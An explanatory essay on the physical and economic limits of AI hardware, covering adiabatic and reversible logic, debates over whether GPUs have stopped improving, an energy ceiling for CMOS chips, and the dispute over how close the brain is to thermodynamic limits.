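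Markov reports that superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin have worked below Landauer's limit, though they apparently can't be made large. On ordinary chips, the Landauer heat is a tiny share of the total, and most of the heat comes from charging and discharging wires. A normal gate suddenly connects a wire to the full supply voltage, which turns ½ × C × V² into heat however good the transistor is. The wire stores the same amount of energy, which also turns to heat when the gate later discharges the wire to ground.

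If the supply voltage rises slowly instead, the voltage on the wire follows just behind. There is then little voltage across the transistor, so it wastes little energy. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back to the power supply, which can reuse it. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the heat from each charging as:

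heat = (2 × R × C / T) × ½ × C × V²

R is the transistor's resistance and T is now the time the voltage takes to rise. If R × C is 1 picosecond, a rise time of 20 picoseconds cuts the loss to 10% of the usual amount, and 200 picoseconds cuts it to 1%.

Recovering this charge requires reversible logic. The charge can return to the supply only through a conducting switch, and as *RENESIS* (2026) explains, no such path exists unless the circuit un-computes the bit. A circuit that has overwritten the information needed to do this has to dump the charge. Losing a bit then dissipates about as much energy as a normal switching event, which is far more than kT ln 2. For a small wire of 0.1 femtofarads at 0.7 volts, it is over 8,000 times as much.

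### Less heat, less speed

By the formula above, running a circuit at half the speed halves the heat per operation. It also halves the number of operations per second, so power falls to a quarter. Two slow chips can match the throughput of one fast chip on half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising use for this approach, because much of its work runs in parallel, and cooler chips could also sit closer together.

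Adiabatic circuits lose serial speed for a second reason besides their slower clock. In the circuits that Łukowski and colleagues simulated, each gate takes a quarter of a clock cycle, so a signal passes through four gates per cycle, compared with 12 to 25 gate delays in an ordinary processor's cycle. Even at the same clock rate, a long chain of dependent logic would therefore take three to six times as long.

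The extra chips can also cost far more than the electricity they save. Suppose an AI chip costs $25,000 and draws 700 watts. Over five years it uses about $2,500 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running ten chips at a tenth of the speed would save most of the $2,500 but add $225,000 in hardware. Slow adiabatic chips make economic sense only if they are very cheap, or if developers can't get enough power or cooling at any reasonable price.

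Slowing down also stops saving energy at some point, because transistors leak all the time and a longer cycle leaks more charge per operation. Other losses don't depend on speed. For example, when the supply voltage falls below a transistor's threshold voltage, the transistor stops conducting and the charge left on the wire is wasted. In simulations by Łukowski and colleagues, adiabatic logic used up to about five times less energy than ordinary CMOS, with the best results at reduced clock rates and higher voltages.

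### The test chips

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic CMOS chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis mainly blames the power supply. It has to store the energy between operations, usually in a coil, which wastes some of it on every cycle. If the supply loses half of the returned energy each time, better logic can save at most the other half.

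DeBenedictis proposes superconducting coils, which lose very little energy but need cooling. By these calculations, one layer of coils could power a 4-by-4-millimetre chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin. A leading AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

The most advanced attempt so far comes from Vaire Computing, a London start-up. One of its scientists, Michael Frank, worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s. In an August 2025 test, Vaire's first chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports. Frank says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy.

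Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives separate results for two circuits running at 500 MHz. An adder used 1.41 times less energy than with ordinary abrupt voltage changes, which matches the 30% saving, and a simple bank of capacitors used 1.77 times less. Vaire's simulations had predicted a factor of 2. If the comparison was with the same adder driven in the ordinary way, the saving over a well-designed conventional adder would be smaller, because reversible circuits need more transistors. However, Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told Clarke in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple and unoptimised.

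DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described Vaire's device as a promising component that needed further demonstrations.

Vaire's long-term goal is a 4,000-fold gain in energy efficiency, which Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) puts 10 or 15 years away. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, Earley expects to keep clock rates close to conventional ones because fairly modest slowing brings most of the benefit. That is plausible for a tenfold gain, but not for a 4,000-fold one. If R × C is 1 picosecond, a 4,000-fold reduction in energy use requires the voltage to rise over 8 nanoseconds. A full cycle with four such phases would take 32 nanoseconds,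 giving a clock rate of about 31 MHz, roughly a hundredth of today's.

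## Is today's hardware close to its practical limits?

The laws of physics allow much better chips than today's, but engineers may not find affordable ways to build them. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on running AI models with numbers stored in fewer bits, thinks engineers have already made most of the improvements they can. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully", and that this rules out both human-level AI (AGI) and an intelligence explosion.

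### Why GPUs might have stopped improving

Dettmers starts from the fact that a chip has to bring data together before it can calculate with it. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient, but the data still has to travel, so memory becomes less efficient relative to calculation with each generation. A processor's several levels of cache all use the same kind of memory, but the larger ones are slower because their data is farther from the arithmetic units. Dettmers thinks a designer could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) on one chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to use it.

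Typical energy costs support this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected costs per bit, which give the following for a 16-bit number:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with one FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | 0.15 | 1 |
| Moving the number across a chip | 9.6 | 64 times |
| Reading it from DRAM | 80 | 530 times |
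| Sending it to another chip | 16–160 | 110–1,100 times |

Dettmers also says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This overstates the growth in energy, because a wire twice as long has twice the capacitance and takes twice the energy to charge.

If data movement is the real obstacle, something else must explain why GPUs have kept getting faster. Dettmers's answer is that their performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that NVIDIA and its competitors have since relied on features they can add only once:

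- 16-bit numbers
- matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor
- hardware that copies blocks of data in the background while the chip calculates
- 8-bit numbers
- 4-bit numbers

A chip that has gone from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can halve their size only twice more. Dettmers expects companies to make small further gains by improving how the chips in a rack share data, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, the only improvements left would be better high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and cheaper packaging, and he doubts that even a superintelligent AI could speed up their development.

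This rests on a general rule that linear progress takes exponentially growing resources. The history of chips doesn't fit this rule, because an 18-fold rise in research was enough to sustain four decades of Moore's law. The rule could still hold from now on, but it needs better support than past progress in computing.

### Idle arithmetic units

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak FLOP/s, and chips running finished models often use less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so they didn't show what the newest chips and largest clusters could do.

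Raising the share of a chip's peak speed that training uses from 20% to 100% would make training five times as fast, though no real program reaches 100%. Even a fivefold gain would equal only about four years of recent progress in performance per dollar, and developers could get it only once.

The low utilisation figure for running models overstates the room for improvement, because the arithmetic units are mostly idle while data arrives from memory. Serving more users at once raises utilisation, but only until reading the data stored for each conversation uses up the memory bandwidth, and raising the bandwidth takes better hardware. Low utilisation therefore partly supports Dettmers. Fu's argument is strongest as a claim about how much more today's chips can do, while Dettmers is mainly concerned with future chips.

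The two disagree less about whether AI is useful. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the MAD Podcast episode in which they debated, sums up Dettmers's practical advice as "use agents or be left behind".

### Memory cells and shorter numbers

Arithmetic needs few of the H100's transistors, but so does its 50-megabyte cache, so Dettmers is only partly right that almost all of a chip's area now goes to memory. The H100 performs about 540,000 16-bit FLOPs per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier takes roughly 4,800 transistors. If each FLOP per cycle needs that many, the arithmetic uses about 3% of the chip's 80 billion transistors. The cache, with six transistors per bit, uses another 3%. The rest are in smaller memories, control logic, circuits for other number formats and connections to other chips.

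The memory is still a problem, because it has nearly stopped shrinking. In a standard SRAM cell, four transistors form a loop that holds the bit, and two more connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. The loop has to be strong enough to keep the bit during a read, but weak enough for a write to change it. In a very small transistor, a few misplaced atoms can upset this balance. The H100's cache has 400 million cells, so a fault rate of one in a million would affect hundreds of them. Designers therefore can't simply use the smallest transistors available. They also long ago packed these cells as tightly as they could, so the layout improvements that still shrink logic do little for memory. TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, needed about 0.021 square micrometres per cell in both its 5-nanometre generation and the main version of its 3-nanometre generation.

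Shorter numbers reduce the demand for memory, but below 4 bits they start to have drawbacks. A 3-bit number can take only 8 values, and a 2-bit number only 4. The scale factor that each block of numbers shares also takes up proportionally more memory. If 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, it adds half a bit to each, which is 12.5% extra at 4 bits and 25% at 2 bits. Coarser numbers also tend to need smaller blocks, and with 8 numbers per block, each "2-bit" number takes up 3 bits. If a model then needs twice as many weights to make up for the lost accuracy, the shorter numbers save no memory.

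Designers can use cleverer codes instead, but the chip has to decode them. Dettmers says the remaining choice is between saving memory and computing more efficiently.

Companies are still finding good trades of this kind. Amazon's upcoming Trainium4 chip will encode numbers in a more elaborate way, according to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. In Amazon's internal tests, this encoding shrank the data a model stores about each conversation by a factor of 3.5 without making the model worse. This is another feature that Amazon can add only once, but it arrived a year after Dettmers had declared the list complete.

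### Did performance per dollar peak in 2018?

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing each dollar of AI chip spending bought. To avoid counting lower precision as progress, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the bits per operation, so a chip that doubles its operations per second by halving the bits per operation gets the same score.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
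|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.65 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.0 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.8 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 |

Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap partly because Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include a large profit.

Averaged over everything sold, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, so someone looking at the data early that year could easily have concluded that progress had stopped. The average then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

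The GB300 offers 37 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's P100 from 2016. Part of that gain came from adding matrix units, which the P100 lacked and which Dettmers counts as an improvement that can't be repeated. Compared with the A100 of 2020, which already had matrix units and HBM, the GB300 offers 3.6 times the performance per dollar, a gain of about 29% a year over five years.

So GPUs didn't peak in 2018, but without new number formats, their performance could grow more slowly over the next five years than over the last five. Epoch AI's adjustment removes only part of the benefit of shorter numbers. Going from 8 bits to 4 can fit up to four times as many multipliers into the same area, which still doubles the adjusted score. However, performance at a constant 16 bits has also grown, by 36% a year. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every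 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes this to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI, none of which is a single feature that designers can use up.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI found that the leading chips became 40% more efficient each year, though its figures stop before Blackwell. OpenAI's data centres offer a rough check on the later period. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold each year, so computing power per watt rose by about a third each year.

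### Gains from whole systems

Peak FLOP/s can't be used to tell whether racks are still improving, because their gains come mostly from memory and the links between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that includes both and estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once. Each request includes 262,000 tokens of earlier text, whose data the system has already stored, and about 1,000 new tokens.

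Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit performance grew 2.6-fold. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a single GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin VR200, the next step after the GB300, should improve on it by a factor of about 2.2.

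The drop from a factor of 8 to a factor of 2.2 is consistent with system-level gains running out, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. But 2.2 in one generation is still a large improvement, and it comes in the period for which Dettmers predicted hardly any. These figures are also modelled, and when Epoch AI checked the GB300 by running the AI model Kimi K3, it got about half the predicted throughput. Nobody can properly test the Rubin forecast yet. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had only recently begun shipping those chips as of autumn 2026 and had recorded no sales from them by the end of July.

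Software could add to the gains from racks. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls running agents "inherently a systems problem", because either the data stored for each conversation has to move between machines or the request has to go to the machine that already holds it. Operators who do this badly end up recomputing the data.

Li's index measures throughput, so it doesn't capture how fast a chip answers a single user. Companies have recently made larger gains in that speed by moving model weights into SRAM. Computertrends reports that Amazon's Trainium3SR system, which opened to selected customers on 1 December 2026, raised the speed of one coding model from just over 400 tokens a second to as many as 2,200. The memory cells in such chips have hardly shrunk, and Amazon, like Cerebras and Groq before it, gets the extra speed by using more silicon.

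Dettmers also predicted that scaling AI models would become physically infeasible in one or two years, and saw signs that their abilities were levelling off. The first year hasn't matched this forecast. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of model ability, above the earlier trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Software and spending also contributed to the record, so it isn't direct evidence about chips.

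### Better chips or more chips?

AI developers' computing power has grown much faster than any chip has improved. Several figures from Epoch AI can be used to roughly estimate how much of this growth came from more hardware and how much from better hardware. The figures on chip sales and training runs come from *Trends in AI* (2026), and those on Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to produce, come from another Epoch AI page.

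| What grew | Total growth | From more hardware | From better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× a year | 1.7× (spending) | 1.5× (per dollar) |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4× a year | 3× (power capacity) | 1.3× (per watt) |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 5× a year | 3.5× (spending) | 1.4× (per dollar) |
| TPU shipments, second to third quarter of 2026 | 2× | 1.65× (chips) | 1.2× (per chip) |

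In every row, adding hardware contributed more than improving it. Even "per chip" is a little misleading, because a Blackwell GPU joins two large pieces of silicon, while the H100 has one.

If chips stopped improving, the growth rate in the first row would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 times a year, as long as buyers kept increasing their spending at the same rate. That would be a serious slowdown but far from a halt. The cost of using AI might fall almost as fast as before, because better hardware accounts for only a small part of the decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on difficult benchmarks has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. If hardware improves by 49% a year, better algorithms and stronger competition between providers account for the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7.

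### An energy ceiling for ordinary chips

Past trends can't show how long chips will keep improving. Ho and colleagues instead estimated how efficient a CMOS processor could ever be. They assumed 4-bit numbers, ordinary temperatures and circuits that turn their switching energy into heat. The estimate excludes reversible, analog and optical computers, as well as designs that calculate inside the memory. In the chips it covers, energy goes to switching transistors, charging wires and leakage.

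**Switching.** The switching energy per FLOP is the energy needed to switch one transistor times the number of transistors that switch. Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy for a switch, but it takes 10 to 100 times more to keep random heat from easily flipping the bit. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors. In a typical circuit, a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, so a FLOP requires at least 30 switches. Control logic and other overheads could raise that to 3,000.

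**Wires.** Each switching transistor must also charge at least one wire, which takes an energy of C × V². Capacitance per centimetre of wire has stayed the same since at least 2007, and better insulating materials could cut it by a factor of four at most. Ho and colleagues generously allowed a factor of 10. Each transistor has about 240 nanometres of wire today, five times the spacing between transistor gates, and they assumed that this ratio would stay the same as transistors shrink.

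**Leakage.** A chip with 80 billion transistors of an older type would waste 520 watts at a typical leakage current of 10 nanoamperes per transistor. In modern FinFETs, the gate surrounds the channel on three sides and shuts off the current much better. A chip with as many FinFETs would waste about 0.01 watts at the lowest leakage reported for them. Ho and colleagues therefore ignored leakage, assuming the voltage doesn't fall too far.

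| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance of wire | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

(The middle values are geometric means, which suit ranges this wide.)

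With the middle values, switching and wires each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP, so the chip would achieve about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Their figure is lower because the two energies add up, so a very high value for either one greatly raises the total, while a very low value cuts it by at most half.

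The spread is large. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

### How far away is the ceiling?

To compare the ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers. A multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about 16 times the circuitry, so the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, which leaves room for a further gain of about 200 times. Because the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, the possible gain ranges from 40 to 1,000 times.

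Newer chips have narrowed the gap somewhat. Meta's MTIA chip, at 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J, is about 140-fold below the ceiling. If the best chips had kept improving by 40% a year since the H100 appeared in 2022, they would have reached about 5.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J by 2026, and the gap would be about 54-fold. The actual gap is probably larger, because NVIDIA has put much of its recent effort into 4-bit arithmetic, which does not improve 16-bit efficiency. At 40% a year, closing a gap of 54- to 140-fold would take another 12 to 15 years.

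Engineers may not reach this ceiling. To reach the middle values in the table, they would have to make wires five times shorter, cut their capacitance threefold and reduce the voltage from 0.7 to 0.24 volts, which together would cut the energy for charging a wire about 130-fold. In its 2022 roadmap, the industry expected much smaller changes by 2037, with gate spacing falling from 48 to 38 nanometres, voltage falling to 0.6 volts and capacitance staying the same. Those changes would cut the energy only 1.7-fold. Unless manufacturers beat their own roadmap, most of the improvement will have to come from designs that switch fewer transistors and charge fewer wires per FLOP.

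The estimate also leaves out most of the data movement that worries Dettmers, because Ho and colleagues counted only wires as short as those inside the arithmetic units. At the ceiling, a 4-bit FLOP would take 0.2 femtojoules. Reading a 4-bit weight from DRAM takes about 20 picojoules at today's 5 picojoules per bit, equal to the energy of about 94,000 of those FLOPs. A model performs two FLOPs per weight for each token, so the chip would have to use each weight it read for about 47,000 tokens before the arithmetic used as much energy as the reading. For an H100 with 16-bit weights, the equivalent figure is under 60 tokens. More efficient arithmetic would therefore save very little energy unless the memory also improved or moved much closer to the arithmetic units.

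Lowering the voltage offers the largest saving in the calculation, but it also slows the chip down. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, a 16-bit multiplier used the least energy per operation at about 0.2 volts. Below that, it ran so slowly that leakage during each operation outweighed the saving. Another study put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current. At 0.5 volts instead of 0.24, the middle values in the table give 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J instead of 9 × 10¹⁵. A chip near the ceiling would do far more work per joule than today's chips, but its clock rate would probably be lower, so a single chain of dependent steps would take longer.

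For now, a chip's electricity costs about a tenth as much as the chip. If chips became very cheap, electricity would set the minimum price of computation. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the central estimate of the limit on energy efficiency, a dollar of electricity would pay for about 10²² 16-bit FLOP. The 10³⁰ FLOP training run that would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices would then need about $100 million of electricity.

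### From the ceiling to Landauer's limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm and about a million-fold if it approached Landauer's limit. Forethought got the first figure by rounding Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate down to the nearest power of ten, so it isn't independent evidence.

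The second figure depends on how many bits a FLOP has to erase. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it loses 8. Forethought assumes 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, that gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, three million times the 10¹³ FLOP/J that Forethought uses for current chips.

Ten erasures is very few for an ordinary circuit. If a 4-bit multiplier has to switch at least 30 transistors, an 8-bit one has to switch about 120, and an irreversible circuit loses energy at every switch. Each switch also needs the 10- to 100-fold margin for reliability. With both corrections, the headroom falls from three million-fold to between 2,500-fold and 25,000-fold. Getting much closer to a million-fold would require circuits that avoid erasing their intermediate results, but Forethought presents the figure as a limit for non-reversible computing.

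At the recent pace of one doubling every two years, a 100-fold gain (between six and seven doublings) would take about 13 years, and a million-fold gain (twenty doublings) would take about 40. Chen and colleagues' roadmap sets a target of a 1,000-fold gain in AI efficiency within ten years. Chips that improve by 40% a year would contribute a factor of 29 in that time. The remaining factor of about 35 would have to come from better algorithms or from hardware improving faster than the recent trend. The roadmap relies on both, and its main hardware proposal is to put memory and arithmetic much closer together.

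## Does the brain show how much room is left?

The brain already keeps its memory next to its computation. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, stores the strength of the connection and applies it in the same place. A human brain has about 200 trillion synapses and runs on 10 to 20 watts, while a single H100 chip draws 700 watts.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and GPU programming, argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is close to the physical limit for any ordinary computer at room temperature, and that chips are approaching the same limit. If so, hardware would have little room left to improve by the time AI reached human level. If the brain were instead a million times below the limit, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and an intelligence explosion could deliver those gains much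 sooner. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) uses this argument against Yudkowsky, who had written that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

### From one bit to a whole brain

Cannell first estimates how much energy a reliable bit operation needs. Landauer's limit at room temperature is about 0.018 electronvolts, but a bit held in place by so little energy ends up in the wrong state nearly half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts, about one switch in a hundred fails, and at 1 electronvolt failures are extremely rare. Since an ordinary computer loses the energy holding a bit in place each time it overwrites that bit, Cannell counts about 1 electronvolt per reliable operation, more than 50 times Landauer's limit.

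He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which copy the bit from one to the next. If each copy uses 1 electronvolt, moving a bit one millimetre takes roughly 100 femtojoules. Weaker signals with a lot of error correction could reduce this to about 10. Real wires on chips use between 10 and 100 femtojoules over the same distance, and Cannell takes this match as evidence that wires can hardly improve.

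Applied to the brain, these costs give two minimum figures:

- **Wiring.** The brain contains about a million kilometres of nerve fibre, carrying around 10 bits a second. At 1 electronvolt per nanometre, this takes about 1 watt.
- **Synapses.** Cannell assumes that a synapse multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of the connection, with a precision of up to 8 bits, or 256 levels. The signal consists of many charged particles, and a random count of N particles varies by about √N. Telling 256 levels apart therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this to 100,000, at a little under 0.1 electronvolts each. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.

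Together they total 1 to 2 watts, so a 10-watt brain would be within about a factor of ten of its limit. By the same accounting, a GPU from 2021 used about 100 times the minimum energy for its transistors, or perhaps 10 times counting the wires.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) applies this to a sudden intelligence explosion. At 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules. A millionfold improvement would leave less than 1 electronvolt for an entire multiplication, which only a reversible computer could achieve. An AI couldn't quickly get a millionfold gain from more hardware either. New GPUs take months or years to develop, and taking over existing ones wouldn't be enough, because Cannell put the world's stock of high-end GPUs at under a million.

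### Does moving a bit have to cost energy?

Most of the criticism concerned the wires. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, points out that thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy used to launch it can be recovered when it slows down.

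In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes explains why real wires still use about as much energy as Cannell's tiles. He uses the standard formula, capacitance times voltage squared, in which energy grows with the wire's length. At 0.5 volts and about the lowest capacitance Intel has reported, a wire uses roughly 20 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

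But no law of physics requires 0.5 volts. Byrnes calculates that a signal of 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the electrical noise in the wire. Chips use about 700 times that voltage because the transistor at the far end of the wire needs it to switch reliably. Since energy grows with the square of the voltage, wires use roughly half a million times as much energy as a 0.7-millivolt signal would require.

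Byrnes also rejects the idea that a bit is copied from tile to tile along a wire. If the voltage at one end of a 0.1-millimetre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the rest of the wire rises almost exactly in step, because the signal crosses the wire in far less time. The two ends never hold different bits, so nothing has to be overwritten along the way.

To use much lower voltages, engineers would need either billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. One candidate is a microscopic mechanical switch that closes by physical contact. Some of these ideas have worked in laboratories, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

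Ege Erdil proposed the simpler test of looking for a cable that beats Cannell's minimum, though he doubted that any would. Another participant, spxtr, then calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could in theory carry 160 gigabits a second while losing 0.9 watts. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation, which works out at about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Ordinary network equipment also beats Cannell's lower figure. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* noted that 10-gigabit Ethernet over 100 metres of copper uses 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, counting traffic in both directions.

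These cables are much too thick for a chip, but they show that the tile energy is not a law of physics. In a reply under Byrnes's post, Cannell regretted calling it "fundamental" and defended a narrower claim, that designers can save energy only by giving up space or speed. He pointed out that thin nerve fibres and chip wires use similar amounts of energy, although evolution and engineers developed them separately. This is some evidence for his claim, but thick, insulated nerve fibres use about 20 times less energy than thin ones, and Cannell thinks carbon nanotubes might use 1,000 times less, at lower speed. The narrower claim is a reasonable forecast for ordinary chips, and it fits the small energy savings on wires in the industry's roadmap.

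### Reliable bits and busy synapses

The estimate of the energy needed for a reliable bit withstood criticism better. DaemonicSigil argued that a computer can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, so a very reliable erasure needs to release only about as much heat as Landauer's limit. Michael Frank, the reversible computing researcher at Vaire, commented under *time and energy costs to erase a bit* that his own figure of about 1 electronvolt was for conventional circuits, which throw the signal's energy away. Slower erasures can in theory get closer to Landauer's limit, but the machinery that controls them also uses energy. Cannell agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

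Yudkowsky disputed the estimate for synapses. In the thread on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he asked how a synapse could be near any limit when each signal releases about 10,000 molecules and lets thousands of ions through the cell membrane, all of which the cell must then pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse needs that many particles to be precise.

This is true only if thinking requires 8-bit multiplication done by counting particles. DaemonicSigil put the thermodynamic minimum for a digital version at 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog one. An ordinary digital circuit would have to switch at least 120 or so transistors at 1 electronvolt each, for a total of about 120 electronvolts, a fiftieth of the analog figure. Wires would add to this, and Cannell argues that a synapse also stores and adjusts its own strength,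 which would take a digital circuit 10,000 transistors or more. Nobody in the debate showed how much of this work intelligence needs.

Two physicists interviewed for a report on the brain's computing power also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain was anywhere near the limit. Neither was discussing Cannell's higher limit for conventional computers. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* lends Cannell some outside support on size, reporting that nerve fibres may already be about as small as physics allows.

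Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the prize, had once given a talk in favour of Cannell's view. He awarded $150 each to Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes for moving the debate forward, but did not rule on who was right. He describes himself as a layman in this field, but he became much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

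### How much does the brain compute?

Comparing the brain's efficiency with a chip's also requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates this in several ways, such as modelling the signals between neurons and comparing parts of the brain with computers that do similar jobs. His range is about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

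For a brain that uses 20 watts, the range gives:

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Brain's efficiency (FLOP/J) | Compared with an H100 | Compared with the ceiling for ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | About a third as efficient | 580 times below |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 36 times as efficient | 6 times below |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,600 times as efficient | 17 times above |

For 16-bit numbers, the H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. At 10 watts, the brain would be twice as efficient.

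If the lowest estimate is right, chips are already more efficient than the brain, so the brain can't be near the limit. If the highest is right, hardware can be thousands of times more efficient than an H100, because the brain already is. Cannell's claim that brains and chips are both fairly close to the limit fits only the middle of the range. For those middle estimates, his claim agrees quite well with the ceiling that Ho and colleagues reached without using the brain or the tile model.

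Cannell's figures contain a similar uncertainty. He counts 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second but thinks a GPU might need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to match them, because most synapses are inactive at any moment and a GPU would do their multiplications anyway. The brain appears 100 times more efficient if we use the second number instead of the first.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree so widely. At Landauer's limit, 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a FLOP erases 10 bits, a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 700,000 times less efficient than the limit allows, close to Yudkowsky's half a million. Cannell's factor of ten is the brain's distance from a much stricter limit, which applies to computers that throw away the energy in every signal.

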